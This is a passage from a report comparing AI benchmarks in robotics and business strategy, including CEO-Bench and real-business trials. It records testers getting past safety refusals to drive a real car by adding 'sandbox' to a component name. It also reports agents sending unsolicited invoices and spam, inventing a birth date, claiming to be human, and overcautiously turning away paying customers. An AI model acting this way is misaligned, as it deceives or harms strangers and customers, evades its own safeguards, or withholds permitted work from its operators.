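It is tempting to set this 96% beside GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 out of 100 and conclude that one system is half as good again as the other. Almost nothing about the two tests is the same:

| | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One: moving brackets from bins to trays | Ten, from crossing a warehouse to doing laundry |
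| Setting | Working production lines | Simulated rooms with changed layouts and lighting |
| Preparation | A few weeks of additional training | Five practice runs per task |
| Control | A model trained to produce movements | A general language model writing code, plus a separate controller for balance |
| Result | 96% | 61 of 100 attempts |

A score over ten tasks includes the ones a system can't do at all, whereas the developer of a factory robot picks a job that suits it. Astra would have scored 100% instead of 61% if the test had contained only the four tasks it completed every time. The specialised model would presumably also do worse over a wider range of tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for the previous version, from July 2026, on five tasks for a five-fingered hand. It succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light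 bulb, 36% at screwing one in, 44% at tying a rubbish bag, 40% at a task with a ziplock bag and 32% at one with a dustpan, an average of 49%.

The tests also favour different systems. Weeks of training would not help a household robot that works in a new kitchen every day, and Astra's ability to prepare with five practice runs would matter little on a production line where the job stays the same for a year.

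### Offices, homes and open ground

People can do most everyday physical tasks without special preparation, so tests in ordinary places provide a clearer human standard for AI systems. In Butter-Bench, which Andon Labs ran in late 2025, a language model controlled a robot vacuum in an office and was asked to "pass the butter". According to DIGITIMES, the robot had to leave its dock, find a pile of packages, work out which one held the butter from clues such as a "keep refrigerated" label, find a user who had moved, deliver the butter, wait for confirmation and return.

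*LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world*, by Jacobs, describes a test that removed most of the difficulty of controlling a body. The robot had a laser scanner and a camera, and the model chose from a few simple actions, such as driving to a given position or taking a picture. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still completed only 40% of tasks, compared with 95% for people under the same conditions. One model spun on the spot without making progress. The robot did not have to handle objects with any skill, so the failures were mostly in planning and spatial judgement. Newer models are much better at both, so the 40% figure reflects performance in late 2025.

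DrivingBench, from 2026, had language models drive a real Toyota Corolla on a 130-metre course of cones in an empty car park. Hi-News.ru's *Впервые нейросети посадили за руль настоящего автомобиля. Доехала только одна* reports that each model received camera images and data such as the car's position, then chose a steering angle, a speed and a duration. The car moved at between 2 and 13 kilometres an hour, and a person kept a foot over the brake. Each model had up to three attempts and reviewed its mistakes between attempts. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 got about halfway on its third, and the other two models covered less than 25 metres.

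Some models, especially Astra, sometimes refused on safety grounds to drive a real car. The testers got them to drive consistently by adding the word "sandbox" to the name of a software component. Counting these refusals as failures would have underrated Astra, as with the biology questions it declined to answer.

Finishing the course is impressive for a model that nobody trained to drive, but it is a long way from competent driving. Waymo's cars, developed for driving over many years, carry passengers on public roads with no safety driver. A general model has the advantage that it can attempt to control the car, the vacuum cleaner and the humanoid without being rebuilt for each. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicts that developers will overcome the delays and unreliability that now limit such models.

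According to *Robot-Use Agents*, the unreliability matters most for work where a mistake could hurt someone, which includes much of what a robot would do in a home.

### Placing robots on a ladder

The OECD's manipulation scale, on which AI stood at level 2 in November 2024, can serve as a ladder for physical skill. Results from 2026 allow a rough update:

| Level | What a system must handle | Evidence from 2026 |
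|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rigid, easily gripped objects in a tidy setting | General language models managed some of this in simulation, but shelved boxes only by squeezing them between the palms |
| 2 | Some clutter and varied shapes | Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded at 74% of general pick-and-place attempts with a two-fingered gripper in July |
| 3 | Distracting objects, and reflective or low-friction surfaces | Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted metal brackets with 96% success, on one job |
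| 4 | Heavy clutter and hidden objects, more slowly than a person | Bins of loose parts come close to this, but nine language models placed five dishes in 90 dishwasher attempts |
| 5 | Any setting, with the skill of a person working against the clock | None of these systems comes near |

The OECD's grades require reliable performance, so the level a system reaches depends on how high a success rate counts as reliable. Google DeepMind reports that version 2.5 succeeds between 30% and 100% more often than earlier versions, depending on the task. If that comparison is with the July model, general pick-and-place would rise from 74% to at least 96%, which is enough for level 2 on most readings of "reliable". The dustpan task would rise from 32% to at most 64%, which is not reliable. The best specialised systems therefore seem to be at level 2 in general and at level 3 on a job their developers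 have trained them for. General language models are closer to level 1 on tasks that require hands.

These placings follow the OECD in grading the state of the art rather than a single product. Epoch AI did the same in a February 2026 review of robots, taking whichever machine was best at each task. It left out robots that follow a script or have a human operator, which make up the large majority of robots now working in industry. A scripted arm that moves boxes with near-perfect reliability would still have to stay at level 1, because someone taught it each position in advance.

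The scale's order of difficulty doesn't always hold for machines. Version 2.5 can tie a bow on a gift box and move liquid with a pipette, which both involve materials the scale treats as difficult. Yet the July model picked up objects from the floor only 46% of the time, compared with 76% from a shelf. A person who can tie a bow can also pick up a box from the floor, but a buyer choosing a robot for a care home would have to check the simple tasks as carefully as the difficult ones.

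A manipulation level does not cover moving from place to place, which the OECD grades on a separate scale. The same language models that could not load a washing machine all crossed a simulated warehouse without touching a package, so a "robotics" grade that averaged the two would describe neither skill accurately. An expert grade would also require comparing the system with skilled workers, such as by using the speeds and error rates of people who sort brackets for a living.

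## Open-ended strategy

Strategy is open-ended when important facts are hidden, results arrive late, and nobody has a complete list of the rules or the available moves. Running a business takes a long chain of decisions under these conditions. A founder who sets the price of a new product may wait months to learn whether it was sensible, and will never know what a different price would have earned. The manager of a sorting robot, by contrast, can see within seconds whether a part is on the right tray. A system that is superb at board games may be poor at open-ended strategy.

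### Closed games

AI systems have beaten the best human players at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016, both games in which players can see the whole board. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, has also beaten professionals at poker, where players can't see one another's cards. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It finished about $1.77 million in chips ahead, or nearly $15 a hand, with the larger compulsory bet set at $100.

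Libratus could handle poker's hidden cards because the rules specify every card and every legal bet. This let it work out much of its strategy beforehand by playing an enormous number of hands against itself. Each hand also ends within minutes with a clear result, and quick, checkable results make a skill easier to train.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a step closer to business because players have to discover the rules and the goal, but the rules stay fixed. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used them to plan. A shopkeeper would struggle to do the same, because a discount that brought in customers in March may bring in none in June if a rival has opened across the road.

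### A simulated software company

A simulation lets every player run the same company. *CEO-Bench* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, puts an AI agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional firm that sells software by subscription. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, runs the firm for 500 simulated days, and is scored on the cash left at the end. If the balance ever falls below zero, the firm is bankrupt and the run stops.

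According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, the agent controls the firm through 34 tools. It writes programs that call these tools to set prices and usage limits, buy advertising, fund research, rent server capacity, pay for customer support and negotiate with large clients. It can also search a database of 19 tables and read a simulated social network. Then it advances the clock by a week and sees the results. At the start of each week, the harness clears the record of the agent's earlier actions, so the agent keeps only what it wrote in a memory file.

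The simulator creates individual customers in 26 groups, and the agent has to pay for market research to discover some of the groups. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. Customers subscribe if the product seems good enough for what it costs, and they reconsider when the next bill is due. The agent never sees these limits or how satisfied customers are, so it has to infer them from sign-ups, cancellations and complaints, as a manager would.

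The full effect of a price rise on cancellations takes a billing cycle to appear. Suppose the firm has 3,000 subscribers whose monthly bills are spread evenly over 30 days, and a third of them will cancel when they are billed at the higher price. About 33 people cancel each day, so the firm takes a month to find out that it has lost 1,000 customers. Each cancellation also damages its reputation, which reduces later sign-ups.

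Causes are hard to separate as well. For each customer group, the simulator calculates the number of potential new customers per day roughly as follows:

expected number = reputation × room left in the market × season × economy × reaction to the firm's posts × surges in demand × (advertising + word of mouth)

If the reputation, season and economy terms each fall by 20%, interest falls to about half its previous level (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). An agent might blame its advertising for the drop, even though the advertising has not changed. Actual interest also varies randomly around its expected level, and figures on the economy come out late. Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect, and they copy broad improvements faster than improvements aimed at one group.

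### What the models earned

The July 2026 revision of *CEO-Bench* has results for 16 models, each with three runs. The researchers rank the models by their best run. These are some of the results:

| Player | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ceiling | $2.2 billion | Not applicable |
| Rule-based player | $15.8 million | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
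| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | Bankrupt by day 59 | 3 of 3 |

Even in their best runs, 13 of the 16 models finished with less than the $1 million they started with. Newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, came out after these tests.

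The rule-based player, which beat them all, uses no language model. It keeps prices, usage limits and product tiers fixed, concentrates advertising and development on a few customer groups, and adjusts server capacity to recent use. The researchers tried a range of settings for these rules on the same simulator and reported the best, so the result is weaker evidence against the models than it first appears. It shows that a simple, steady plan can work at NovaMind, but not that a person new to the firm would have chosen that plan on the first day.

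The ceiling is generous in a different way, since only a player who knew nearly everything the simulator hides could come close to it. It is the total that all 26 groups would pay at the highest prices the market could support, minus costs and an allowance for friction. Fable 5's best run reached about 0.6% of the ceiling and the rule-based player about 0.7%, so the benchmark is far from saturated, but neither percentage measures how well a competent manager would do.

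The ranking is also unstable. In June, The Decoder reported best runs of $47.2 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5, all ahead of the rule-based player's $15.8 million. In the July revision, Fable 5's figure was almost three-quarters lower and GPT-5.5 had barely any money left. The rule-based player's score stayed the same, so the best models no longer beat it. The difference could come from new runs, changes in how the researchers set up the models, or changes to the simulator that don't affect a fixed plan.

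Taking the best of three runs makes unreliable models look better. A model with a one-in-three chance of turning a profit in any run has about a 70% chance, 1 − (2/3)³, of at least one profitable run in three. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run made it look nearly as good as Fable 5, but in its other two runs the firm went bankrupt around day 190.

### Signs of skill

The better models did some things a good manager would do. Each customer group responds best to one advertising channel, which the agent has to find by studying past results. Guessing would put about 20% of spending into the right channel. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put in more than that, while three of the weakest models put in less. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also forecast their cash four weeks ahead with much smaller errors, at least early in the run. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, which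 competitors are slower to copy, while Grok 4.20 spent 11%.

These comparisons involve only a handful of models, and a model that is better at everything would also forecast better, so they can't show which habit earned the money. They do show that the leading models gathered evidence and acted on it.

Two of the three profitable models lost all their customers before the simulation ended. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base but had lost it all by the midpoint, and GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week. Only the final cash counts, so an agent can reasonably run the firm down as day 500 approaches, but an owner who planned to keep the firm would consider losing every customer a failure.

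When the researchers removed the competitors from a run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the task became much easier, which suggests that keeping up with a changing market is a large part of the difficulty. Shortening the run to 50 days didn't help, since no model they tested finished above its starting balance. Switching to Claude Code and Codex, two harnesses designed for programming, made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol act less often and earn less. A model's strategy grade can therefore depend on the harness it runs in.

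### Fifteen real businesses

Money from real customers is harder to earn. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), AI agents think of their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results, from 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. Every business had an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email.

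The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers, required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, and excluded anything that a customer could get by asking a chatbot. The businesses launched on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. All 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
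| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first by spending little. It spent about $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. It also declined to accept websites' terms on behalf of its businesses and asked people for help 21 times, although the rules allowed no help.

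Fable 5.2 was the only model that sold things regularly. Its two best-selling lines were energy-code reports, which builders need for permits, and same-day funeral programmes. The funeral business brought in $338 from two sales but lost $503, more than any of the other 14 businesses.

Every sale came from Google Ads. By Faisal's figures, 1.7% of clicks on Fable's ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Fable's five businesses together lost $1,013 on revenue of $698, so they spent about $1,711. If they had converted clicks at 4% with the same spending and average order, revenue would have been about $1,642 and the combined loss about $69, or $14 per business. This is a rough estimate, since the 4% presumably includes established, better-known firms, and extra orders would have cost something to fulfil. But it suggests that Fable was closer to breaking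 even than its second place implies.

None of these figures includes the cost of running the models. A trial by another company suggests that it could easily exceed everything else.

### The Bottleneck Labs trials

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial with a looser brief. Seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours, with the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Their only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together they spent about $360 on purchases, and the computing to run them cost about $2,800.

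The agents made some very bad decisions. Qwen 3.8 sold audits of software projects, and when its email providers blocked it for sending too many messages, it sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. Grok 4.5 collected email addresses from a job-seekers' forum and sent repeated offers to rewrite people's CVs until one recipient complained publicly. Meta's Muse was inactive for more than 40 hours in a row. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and shut down the email accounts.

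The seven businesses attracted 11 genuine visitors in total and earned no revenue. If 4% of visitors normally buy, the chance that none of 11 would buy is 0.96¹¹, or about 64%, so the lack of sales is weak evidence about the quality of what the agents were selling. The trial does show that the agents failed at attracting visitors, which is a large part of starting a business.

In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent ran an existing iPhone app for 24 hours. The app went from 61 users to 66, with no new revenue. The agent spent $99.50 of the $350 in cash on a testing service, where it offered testers an incentive to buy the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and finally made the app free.

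Many of that agent's problems had little to do with strategy. Bot checks kept it off sites such as Reddit, it couldn't log in to the advertising platforms, and a fault in the bank's software hid its payment card's security code. The computer also ran out of memory and froze for three hours, which the agent didn't notice. A person with the same plan could have posted on Reddit and bought the advertisements.

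### Vending machines, simulated and real

Models have done much better in simulated businesses than in real ones. Vending-Bench 2, also from Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000. Nine months later, Fable 5.2, a newer and stronger model, lost money in all five of its real businesses.

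The two tasks also differ in how agents get customers. A vending machine already has a location and passing customers, while the agents in MMM-Bench had to find buyers for unknown websites. *CEO-Bench* adds two criticisms of Vending-Bench. A language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that a real supplier would ignore. The test also lets an agent make money fairly steadily, whereas NovaMind needs large investments that pay off much later.

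Real customers can also be harder to handle than simulated ones. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Labs' work, including a vending machine that an AI agent ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into steep discounts, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

### Whether the losses show weak strategy

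The losses in the real businesses may not show that AI systems are weak at strategy, because the runs were short. Advertising costs money on the first day, while repeat customers, recommendations and search rankings take weeks or months to build. Most new businesses run by people would probably also show a loss after 77 hours.

One longer trial suggests that time alone doesn't solve the problem. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which runs on a Claude model, $100,000 to run a shop in San Francisco, the same sum as in Mustafa Suleyman's proposed test. According to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, Luna was down $62,000 after four months. Rent of $7,500 a month accounts for about $30,000 of that, and new shops often lose money. But Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close,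 and an employee said that Luna forgot things. These are ordinary management failures that would still hurt the shop in its third year.

Another problem is that, with only five businesses per model, a single one can change the result considerably. Without the funeral business, Fable's average loss in MMM-Bench falls from $203 to about $128, and Astra's lead shrinks from $113 to $38.

The ban on unsolicited messages may have reduced the MMM-Bench agents' sales, since many small firms find their first customers by approaching them. The ban can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in the Bottleneck trial sent 2,797 emails and sold nothing. But mass emailing is a poor way to approach customers, and someone selling energy-code reports might do better by telephoning ten local builders.

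The agents also lacked things that every adult has, such as a date of birth. When a sign-up form asked for one, Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date, while Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. An honest agent may therefore lose access to a service that a dishonest agent or a person can use, and earn less for reasons unrelated to its judgement.

Profit is a particularly awkward measure over a few days. All 15 businesses lost money, so one that spent nothing would have beaten them. Suppose a founder can spend $200 testing an idea that has a 10% chance of eventually earning $5,000. The expected gain is 0.1 × $5,000 − $200 = $300, so the test is worth making, but in a 77-hour contest it would nearly always show up as a $200 loss. Andon Labs ranks the models by profit, which favours Astra, while a ranking by revenue would favour Fable. Neither ranking shows which businesses were worth another month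 of funding, which is what an investor would want to know.

A comparison with people would be more informative than any of these adjustments. MMM-Bench reports no results for people given the same $1,000, 77 hours and rules, and the main results of CEO-Bench compare the models with fixed rules and a theoretical ceiling. Most people might well go bankrupt at NovaMind. On Morris and colleagues' scale, even the lowest grade above "No AI" requires a comparison with unskilled people, so these scores can't place a model at any level.

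CEO-Bench is still better evidence of a weakness than the real businesses in MMM-Bench are. Its runs are long, nothing stops an agent from using the tools, and every model faces the same company. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in two others with the same starting conditions. That inconsistency is a serious fault in a manager, and we can see it without a human score. Testing the MMM-Bench agents for the same fault would take many more businesses, months instead of days, and a budget that lets some businesses fail.

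## Why the same system is strong in one domain and weak in another

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 research problems in physics and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did, but it couldn't get any laundry into a simulated washing machine. Researchers have offered four main explanations for gaps like this:

- Training works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check.
- Developers have far more text to train on than records of physical action.
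- Developers train systems on tasks that resemble the benchmarks.
- Some systems reason well but see poorly, forget what they learn or run in an unhelpful harness.

More than one of these explanations may be true. They predict different results when somebody formalises a weak domain by giving it fixed rules, a definite goal and an automatic score.

### The jagged frontier

The term "jagged technological frontier" comes from an experiment that first circulated in 2023. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave realistic work to 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group and randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts.

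About half of the consultants planned the launch of a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and scored about 32% higher on quality than those without it.

The other half of the consultants had to advise a chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without guidance. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company staff contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training. The consultants with AI got higher marks for the coherence of their recommendations, so their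 wrong answers were more persuasive.

"Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" (2023) describes a boundary between tasks on which AI helps people and tasks on which it makes their work worse. The boundary is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. The researchers chose the tasks for each side, so the experiment can't show how common such surprises are. It used a model from April 2023, which makes it weak evidence of where the boundary is now. It also measured people using AI, not AI alone. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" for the uneven abilities of the models themselves.

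### Answers that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In mathematics, a program can compare thousands of final answers with the correct ones in seconds, but nobody can score a shopkeeper's pricing decision that quickly.

In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* concluded that AI could already automate a task reliably if the training data covered the subject well and the task gave feedback that a program could verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They discuss attempts to automate AI research, where the goal in most tests is to improve a known score.

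The main evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes from two trials. Each trial gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished paper that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. It couldn't look up the findings because nobody had published them. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

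The agents did all the engineering without help, but human reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. They also had other AI systems review their drafts over dozens of rounds. These AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so a lack of feedback can't be the whole problem.

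Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work. Two of the study's leaders acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their well-known position in the debate over AI progress could have influenced the research. One round of trials also can't show that the gap is growing. That would require giving newer models the same kind of project, which the team plans to do.

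In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism directly on small language models. They trained copies of one model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, and a program checked its final answers. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, and a reward model (a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer) scored its replies.

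| Training | Competition mathematics | Harder competition mathematics | Win rate in open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8% | 14.3% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 61.2% |

The copy that practised mathematics ended far behind in conversation. More of the same practice probably wouldn't have helped, because a similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts had a win rate of only 30.3%. But the copy that practised conversation almost matched the other copy at mathematics, without ever seeing a correct answer.

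An automatic check therefore isn't essential. A system seems to improve wherever somebody can score many attempts easily and reasonably well, and a reward model can do that for a one-minute conversation. Building one for a business plan would be much harder, because few plans come with a record of how they turned out. The experiment used small models, and another AI system judged the conversations, so it is only a rough guide to the largest models.

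This explanation would be in doubt if systems became excellent at work that nobody could score quickly, or if they kept failing at a task after developers had trained them on it with a good automatic score.

### Plenty of text, few records of movement

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. He attributed this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to become good at seeing and moving, so both feel effortless to us, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

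A more recent explanation for the same pattern is the difference in available training data. People have written down a great deal of reasoning, but hardly anyone records the forces and finger positions involved in picking up a cup. Goldberg (2025) estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset at the time held about one year of recordings.

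Robot datasets have grown since then. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of systems that turn images and instructions into movement, leading developers now report 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data, and one reports "tens of thousands". *PrimeSim* (2026) pools 30,110 hours of data from 22 kinds of robot, some of it simulated. That is about 3.4 years of continuous recording, so on Goldberg's estimate there would still be about 29,000 times as much text and image data.

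The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has collected 22 years of data from machines that sort packages, but a robot trained only on those recordings would learn little about folding clothes.

Other kinds of data fill only part of the gap. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, explains that pictures with captions can teach a robot to recognise a cup but contain no commands, forces or timing. Without web data in its training, one robot model did about as well on familiar household tasks but worse with unfamiliar kinds of object.

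Goldberg adds that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably recover precise finger movements from it. Simulation works well for teaching robots to walk or fly but is much less reliable for teaching them to handle objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

A recent experiment suggests that the shortage of data may matter less than it seemed. In *RoboHarness* (Qu, Chen and Zhang, 2026), a language model controlled a simulated robot without any robot training. The model marks points on the camera image, such as two spots on the rim of a cup, and software tracks their positions in three dimensions. The model then specifies a geometric relation, such as a fingertip touching one of the points, and the software finds and carries out a movement that achieves it.

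On ten household tasks, scored with partial credit, the language model averaged 44.5%, and the best of four systems trained on robot data averaged 34.8%. In a separate test with 100 rigid objects, language models using this harness picked up between 68 and 86. A system trained on a few hours of demonstrations picked up 61, more than several systems trained on thousands of hours.

These results have several weaknesses. The researchers ran each household task only five times and wrote step-by-step instructions for each. In the test with 100 objects, the language models picked things up from the floor, while the other systems picked them up from a table. The language model also depended on movement-planning software that engineers had written. This is close to Goldberg's proposal for getting robots into useful work while the data accumulates. Engineers can evidently work around scarce data when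 a robot has to grasp a rigid object, but cloth and liquids may be harder.

Scarce data may also help explain why AI systems are weak at business strategy. There are plenty of books about running a company, but few complete records of a company's decisions, what its managers knew at the time and what happened next.

### Training that resembles the test

Developers can train systems on tasks similar to the benchmarks their customers watch. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, so a private set of questions exposes the problem. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a form of overfitting that a private set can miss. A model that has trained on a great many puzzles like the private ones will do better in that format than its general ability would suggest, even if it has never seen the private puzzles themselves.

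Gemini 3 used the ARC benchmark's colour numbering unprompted, which is evidence that it had been exposed to ARC puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation couldn't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it had raised the score. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't help solve a puzzle, so the model's use of the numbering isn't evidence of an unfair advantage.

A more recent case is Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. It gained much less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Its Witness score of 43.4 statistically tied with those of Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It did worse than its predecessor on a puzzle with less familiar rules, and Ning thought the pattern was consistent with training on that genre of game.

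The inference is weak for several reasons. Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used. The Decoder reports that Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, thought the poor result on one unusual game could be a fluke, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

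ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring may also exaggerate the difference. If a system goes from needing four times as many actions as a person to needing twice as many, its score rises from about 6% to 25%, but without squaring it would only double.

Results are mixed on other puzzles that developers are unlikely to have trained on. In *Kimi K3 is Open, Opus 5 is Good*, Migdał and Grabowski tested models on the puzzle game *Baba Is You* and saw no sign that the models already knew the solutions. In *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text-based adventure game*, the designer of a ten-room adventure written from scratch reports that Opus 5 was the first model to finish it, though this is only one game.

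A better test would compare how much successive models improve on public and secret tasks. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* could provide the secret tasks, because it uses 100 positions from a well-known game that Epoch AI doesn't name. If new models improved as much on secret games as on famous benchmarks, training towards the benchmarks would explain little of the improvement.

Training for a test can also build broader skill. Ning points out that coding models first mastered simple benchmarks, then did well in competitions with new problems, and eventually became useful coding agents. Training on many varied puzzle games could have a similar effect.

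### Perception, memory and the harness

A system may reason well and still fail because it misreads an image, forgets what it has learned or has no convenient way to act. A better harness should then reveal an ability that was already there. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped when the harness kept the model's reasoning between moves. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar jump for Opus 5, from 30.2% in the official test, although the two runs may have used different games. Qu and colleagues make the same argument about robots, attributing the main weakness to the controls that a language model receives.

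A harness can also supply the ability that a test is supposed to measure. Qu and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for the household tasks because language models often knocked things over, fell or got stuck. The 44.5% therefore partly reflects those instructions. To separate the model's ability from the harness's contribution, a tester could keep the harness fixed and give the system tasks the harness's builders had never seen.

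Changing the harness doesn't always help. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their research projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and saw nearly all of the same failures. Two leading models in *CEO-Bench* also earned less in harnesses designed for programming.

Memory could still be part of the problem, because the research agents gradually stopped following explicit rules about how to spend their time and how long the paper could be. The study's co-authors disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others that they became stuck on their early ideas and couldn't use feedback.

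### Whether formal tasks close the gap

Each explanation makes a different prediction about a weak domain that somebody formalises:

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | The gap closes once developers train on the formal version | Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% in March to 99.9% in September, but most models lost money in *CEO-Bench* in July |
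| Scarce records of movement | The gap stays open unless developers can generate realistic practice | Language models still failed at laundry in a simulation with clear goals and scores |
| Training that resembles the test | The score rises much faster than performance on similar but unfamiliar tasks | Opus 5 gained far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Perception, memory and the harness | The gap closes if the formal version is easier to see, remember and control | Keeping its reasoning took GPT-6 Astra close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but a change of model and harness didn't rescue the research project |

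The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is little help in choosing between the four explanations, because three of them could account for it. The games are scored automatically, developers knew the format in advance, and a good harness makes the games much easier. The fourth explanation, the shortage of movement data, doesn't apply because the games need no robot data.

Formal tasks that systems still do badly are more informative. The humanoid test shows that a clear goal and an automatic score aren't enough by themselves. However, the explanation based on checkable answers concerns what developers train on, and they may not have trained these models to load a washing machine. If the models still couldn't do it after extensive training, that explanation would look much weaker.

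*CEO-Bench* would be a better test, because running the simulated company involves no physical work or vision and a developer can repeat the simulation as often as it likes. If models that had practised on many such companies became reliably profitable in a new one, that would be strong evidence that they had previously lacked scored practice. If they succeeded only at companies that closely resembled their training, the result would favour the explanation based on test preparation.

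Formalising a task can also remove what made it hard. The simulated vending machine, for example, came with customers, whereas a new business would have to find them. AI as Normal Technology expects rapid progress in making AI systems faster and cheaper, which a program can measure. The research agents failed at deciding which research question deserved six days of work, which is much harder to score.

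## Choosing the human comparison and the testing conditions

To turn a score into a capability level, a grader needs results from people tested under the same conditions. *CEO-Bench* and MMM-Bench lack these results. Collecting them takes time and money, because the grader has to decide who counts as skilled, then recruit, pay, time and equip those people. The grader also has to decide what the AI system may use.

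### Finding skilled people

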